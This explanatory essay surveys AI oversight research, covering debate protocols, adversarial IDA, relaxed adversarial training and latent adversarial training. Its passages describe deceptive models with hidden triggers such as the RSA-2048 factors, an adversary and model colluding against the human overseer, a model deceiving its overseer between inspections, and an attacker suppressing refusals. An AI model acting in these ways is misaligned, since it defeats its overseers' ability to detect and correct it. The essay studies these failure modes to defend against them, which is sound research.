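In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and Irving's plain-language account of the protocol, Barnes praised the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about how serious obfuscation is. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples from 2020, because the stability condition excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and Irving agree that it is still unknown whether most questions have stable arguments.

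*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a later protocol and quantifies the effect of instability. Bob either objects that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors or picks one of her subclaims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. In the drug example, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim if Alice is lying about the majority. Over d levels his chance is at least 1/ρ^d, so he needs on the order of ρ^d attempts. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it uses human judgement only for verdicts on individual claims.

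The whole car will last only if both halves last, and the same is true at every level, so ρ is 2. Over seven levels, ρ^d is 128, the number of parts. Unless the claim can be argued more robustly, searching the tree has no substantial advantage over checking every part. Hubinger's log n remains possible only if the adversary knows something about where the fault is that such checks don't reveal.

The first test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models failed too early to provide evidence about obfuscation. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as prover and estimator on reading-comprehension questions, with larger language models judging the final claims. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter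 model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to 50%.

Guan and Hou do not regard the result as a refutation. They blame it on a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models learn in training. Models that cannot split a question coherently are a poor test of either explanation. Ordinary debate also seems to need a minimum level of ability. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy, in which a single model advises the judge, only when the judge was capable enough. Guan and Hou used shallow trees and did not measure obfuscation, which they propose to test only after training works.

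## How the adversary can fail, and the different adversary of relaxed adversarial training

Hubinger hoped the adversary would make IDA safer, but in *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* he warned that it might make IDA less safe. One model could become much stronger than the other, the two could cooperate to keep H away from a question, or ML could misbehave only in a situation that training cannot produce. He suggested a remedy for unequal strength and called the other two problems open.

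### Unequal strength and cooperation

If ML improves much faster than Adv, Adv can no longer predict which of ML's answers are wrong. H then works on the wrong subquestions, and bad answers pass the confidence threshold. Hubinger calls this a failure of robustness to relative scale, meaning that the scheme works only while its parts are about equally capable. A much stronger Adv is less obviously a problem, since the procedure needs accurate scores. But if Adv optimized for something other than accuracy, neither ML nor H would be well placed to notice.

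Hubinger's possible remedy is to let each model call the other. Before scoring an estimate of repair costs, Adv could query ML about what usually breaks in a ten-year-old car, and ML could query Adv about the weakest part of a draft answer. Any improvement in one model would then help the other. But a weak Adv would be relying on a strong ML to help judge ML's own answers, which only works if ML's help is honest. The calls also give the two models a channel to cooperate.

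The two models can cooperate against H only if both are optimisers, meaning that they search internally for ways to achieve some goal, and their goals differ from what their losses reward. Suppose both have goals that benefit from a false estimate of what replacement cars cost. Adv could give that estimate a score of +8 and the old car's costs a score of −2. With noise at the standard scale, H would then work through the replacement's price about once in 22,000 runs. Even a perfect answer should score only about zero, but amplification corrects a score only when someone works through the question. In the iteration phase, ML replaces H whenever the score is above α.

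Trainers could send H a fixed share of questions regardless of Adv's scores, which would stop the probability from falling to almost nothing. However, random checks do not help if every answer ML gives during training is good.

### A trigger that training cannot produce

Christiano illustrated this case with a model that behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, but no one is able to find them, so even an adversary that understood exactly how the model works could not write an input that makes it misbehave. Once someone publishes the factors, the model may come across them in ordinary use and misbehave.

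RSA-2048 was still unfactored on 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?*, a website that monitors factoring records. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of the largest challenge number broken so far, which Weis found with the AI model Claude in September 2026. By the monitoring site's estimates, that computation took about 30 GPU-years, and factoring RSA-2048 by the same method would take about 35 billion times as much work. Google DeepMind's AI agents have since made 1024-bit keys easier to attack, but 2048-bit keys remain secure (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). A model whose trigger was the factors of RSA-896 could have passed every test until September 2026, but those factors are now on Weis's page.

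In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger gives other examples of triggers. A model could look for signs that the year is 2030, which an adversary can fake more easily. It could also wait for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had proved in 2019. The adversary could not even show that such a proof existed, whereas RSA-2048 certainly has factors.

Adv does not protect against any of these triggers. ML's answers in training are good, so accurate scores would be high. This is a problem of inner alignment, that is, whether a trained model pursues the objective it was trained on. Solving it requires a way to penalise ML for what it would do in a situation that the trainers can describe but not create.

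### Christiano's relaxation

Christiano was working on this problem before the 2019 proposal. In 2018 he distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly because it doesn't know how to handle something, from malign ones, in which it works competently towards the wrong goal. He was mainly concerned with malign failures and considered adversarial training one way to remove them. In this method, an adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails catastrophically, and the trainers penalise the model for failing on them.

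The search will miss some failures. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. At that rate, about a year of searching would find the first 24, and each further failure would double the total time. The world is much more complex than any training procedure and will eventually produce failures that the adversary missed. Christiano therefore looked for ways to make failures easier for the adversary to find, such as giving it tools for inspecting the model's internals, letting it alter some of the model's internal computation, or amplifying it.

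Christiano relaxes the problem by accepting a description of a situation, which Hubinger calls a pseudo-input, in place of an actual input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid pseudo-input, although nobody can write down an example. Christiano wanted it to be easy for the adversary to find a bad pseudo-input if one exists, and easy enough for a good model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input. The second requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could behave well in a situation defined by its own bad behaviour.

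The standard is acceptable behaviour, which is much less demanding than good performance. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. Christiano's idea was that people could be happy with a model that always behaves acceptably and performs well on average, as long as requiring acceptable behaviour doesn't make training much harder.

### Hubinger's penalty

In September 2019 Hubinger turned this idea into a penalty that trainers could add to the loss of a model M. The adversary asks the amplified model, Amp(M), for a pseudo-input α on which M is particularly likely to behave unacceptably. In the simplest version, Amp(M) then judges whether M is unacceptable on α, and the penalty is one if so and zero if not.

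Hubinger preferred a version with probabilities, which Amp(M) also estimates:

penalty = P(α occurs in deployment) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given that α occurs)

Suppose Amp(M) estimates a 10% chance that M will come across the factors of RSA-2048 while in use, and a 90% chance that M would then behave unacceptably. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Amp(M) has to predict what M would do with the factors, but it can do this without anyone factoring the number.

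The probabilities also remove the need to forbid descriptions that include the bad outcome, such as "a situation in which M kills everyone". This description makes the second factor equal to one by definition, but if M is safe, the first factor should be close to zero. Such descriptions don't make the problem easier, though, because to estimate the first factor, Amp(M) has to determine how likely M is to kill everyone, which is the original question.

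For any single α, the penalty is at most the total probability that M behaves unacceptably. If M has one trigger that contributes 9% and an unrelated one that contributes 5%, the penalty reflects only the larger, and the adversary has to find the other after training has removed the first. The penalty equals the total probability if the worst pseudo-input covers every case in which M would behave unacceptably, as one commenter on the post noted in correcting Hubinger's account.

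Ordinary testing gives a much weaker guarantee. Hubinger considers a model that has behaved acceptably in all n training steps and will take m steps in deployment. If every rate of acceptable behaviour was equally likely beforehand, the probability of at least one unacceptable action in deployment is m/(m + n + 1). After a million acceptable training steps, that is about 1% for 10,000 deployment steps and 50% for a million. The formula also assumes that deployment is indistinguishable from training. If the two can be distinguished, a model with a hidden trigger could behave acceptably throughout training and still act unacceptably in deployment.

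### Why everything depends on transparency

Amp(M) starts out uncertain about what M would do, so an opaque model gets a substantial penalty because Amp(M) can't rule out that it will misbehave. Flagging dangerous models is therefore fairly easy. Clearing a safe one is much harder, because Amp(M) has to become confident about M's behaviour in situations it can't test. For the RSA-2048 trigger, Amp(M) would have to find out from M's internals that M checks for the factors and changes its behaviour if they appear.

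So training has to be able to find, without much extra difficulty, a model that is capable, acceptable and transparent enough for Amp(M) to verify. Hubinger thought this was the most critical condition. He suggested that developers might meet it by inspecting the trained network, rewarding transparency during training, choosing an architecture that is easier to understand, or combining these methods. If no such method exists, he wrote, the approach has little chance of working.

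The judge must also be trustworthy, although it is built from the model it judges. Hubinger proposes keeping humans involved and using an earlier version of M that the trainers already trust. If the overseer finds unacceptable behaviour, it can search saved versions for the point where the behaviour began, and the trainers can resume training from just before that point. This works only if M cannot learn to deceive the overseer between inspections.

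Several commenters questioned whether the penalty would work even with good tools. One worried that training against a test of acceptability would produce a model that merely appears acceptable, making its bad behaviour harder to detect. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the test only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the trainers face an ordinary overfitting problem, which he thought they could solve. He hoped to use the signal to enforce some property that is easy to verify and rules out deception, such as myopia (roughly, optimising only for the current step).

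The reply depends on catching the problem early. Christiano had been more cautious in 2018, warning that repeated selection might remove the failures people can understand and leave the ones they can't. He thought developers who were at all unsure of their tools should treat a catastrophic failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Another commenter pointed out that finding a bad situation is usually harder than recognising one, because the adversary has to come up with the trigger while M only has to respond when it appears. In conversation, Hubinger answered that many such cases involve a model that would become unacceptable if it had more information or more time to think. If M has already worked out when it will misbehave and is sufficiently transparent, the adversary can look inside M for the trigger instead of having to come up with it independently. But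 if M has not yet formed such a plan, the adversary has no plan to find, and Hubinger counts this among the hard cases in his post.

The same commenter noticed a possible circularity. Once the adversary proposes a situation, training makes M safer there, so the adversary may stop proposing it, and the problem could then return. Hubinger said he now preferred to skip pseudo-inputs and inspect M directly for a property such as myopia. That avoids the circularity but depends even more on transparency.

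### The two adversaries compared

Hubinger writes "Adv" for the adversary in both posts, but they do different jobs.

| | Adversarial IDA | Relaxed adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | A question and ML's answer to it | The model, ideally with tools for inspecting its internals |
| Outputs | A score for the answer | A description of a situation in which the model may behave unacceptably |
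| Trained on | ML's losses | The amplified model's answers, or a reward for finding situations with a high penalty |
| Use of the output | Chooses which subquestion H works through | Determines the penalty in the model's loss |
| Meant to secure | Fewer human answers and faster discovery of errors | Acceptable behaviour, even in situations that training can't produce |

An honest error about the price of a gearbox matters in the 2019 proposal because H's work could correct it, but it is acceptable in relaxed adversarial training. If a model answers well now but will misbehave once it sees the factors of RSA-2048, its current answers deserve high scores under the 2019 proposal, while relaxed adversarial training should penalise it for its future behaviour.

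A searching adversary could supply starting questions for the amplification procedure. H and ML need text to work on, so a pseudo-input is useful there only if someone can turn it into a written question.

### One loss for answers and acceptability

Hubinger's 2020 overview of eleven proposals combines relaxed adversarial training with imitative amplification, the form of IDA in which a model learns to copy the amplified model's answers. In outline, the loss has two parts:

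loss = difference between M's answer and Amp(M)'s answer + penalty for unacceptable behaviour

The penalty is meant to stop M from learning to imitate Amp(M)'s answers for the wrong reasons, such as biding its time until deployment. Another proposal in the overview pairs imitative amplification with intermittent oversight. In the combined loss, the result of the inspection changes what M learns, so the worry about training M to look acceptable applies fully.

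Amp(M) provides the answers for M to copy, searches for bad situations and judges them. Since it is built from M, it should improve as M does, which reduces the danger of one outgrowing the other. The loss also omits the separate scoring adversary of 2019, which could have cooperated with M. But M now helps to oversee itself, so a misaligned M could corrupt both terms of the loss.

### Experiments on adversarial training

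Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test of adversarial training for very high reliability. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler followed Christiano in dividing the alignment problem into the difficulty of judging a system's outputs and the need to avoid rare catastrophes. IDA mainly addresses the first, while Redwood's experiment was about the second.

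A language model continued short passages of fiction, and a classifier had to reject every continuation in which someone was injured. Injuries stood in for catastrophes. Contractors tried to write passages that included an injury but that the classifier would accept. Some contractors used a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The team then retrained the classifier on the successful attacks.

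With a very cautious threshold, even the baseline classifier cut the rate of injurious continuations on ordinary passages from about 2.4% to 0.003%. Adversarial training roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. Training had no measurable effect on ordinary passages, where failures were already almost too rare to count. A determined person could still find a failure in under an hour. The contractors had to write actual passages, so the experiment did not test pseudo-inputs.

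In 2024, researchers including Hubinger found that adversarial training can leave a planted hidden behaviour in place while teaching the model to hide it better.

Latent adversarial training is closer to Christiano's suggestion that the adversary might alter the model's internal computation. The trainers disturb the activations, which are the numbers a network passes between its layers. They choose disturbances that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well anyway. If a model checks for the factors of RSA-2048, a disturbance might switch the check's result from "absent" to "present" even though nobody knows the factors. This could fail if the check is spread through the network so that no small disturbance can switch its result.

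Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* that the method could remove planted backdoors even when the trainers didn't know the trigger. But the trainers had to know what kind of behaviour they wanted to remove, and developers may not know this when a model has become deceptive by itself.

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas et al., 2025) examined how a small Llama model represented refusing harmful requests. After latent adversarial training, the model better resisted attacks derived from other models. But its refusals depended on a more concentrated pattern of activations, and an attacker who extracted that pattern from the model itself could suppress the refusals more effectively than in models trained by other methods. Robustness to the disturbances used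 in training evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to every internal change.

### How far transparency has come

Developers are not close to the transparency that Hubinger's scheme requires, and two leading research teams have moved away from the most direct route to it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks to more practical problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

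Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, which makes it riskier to rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning alone. Anthropic's team is therefore developing monitors that read a model's activations directly. Tools that translate internal activity into text are now useful enough for production monitors, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

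Hubinger's penalty needs more than this kind of monitoring. A monitor that reads activations as a model runs might detect when the model recognises the factors of RSA-2048, but by then the model is already in use. To penalise the trigger in training, the overseer would have to find the dormant check for those factors and predict what the model would do if the check succeeded.
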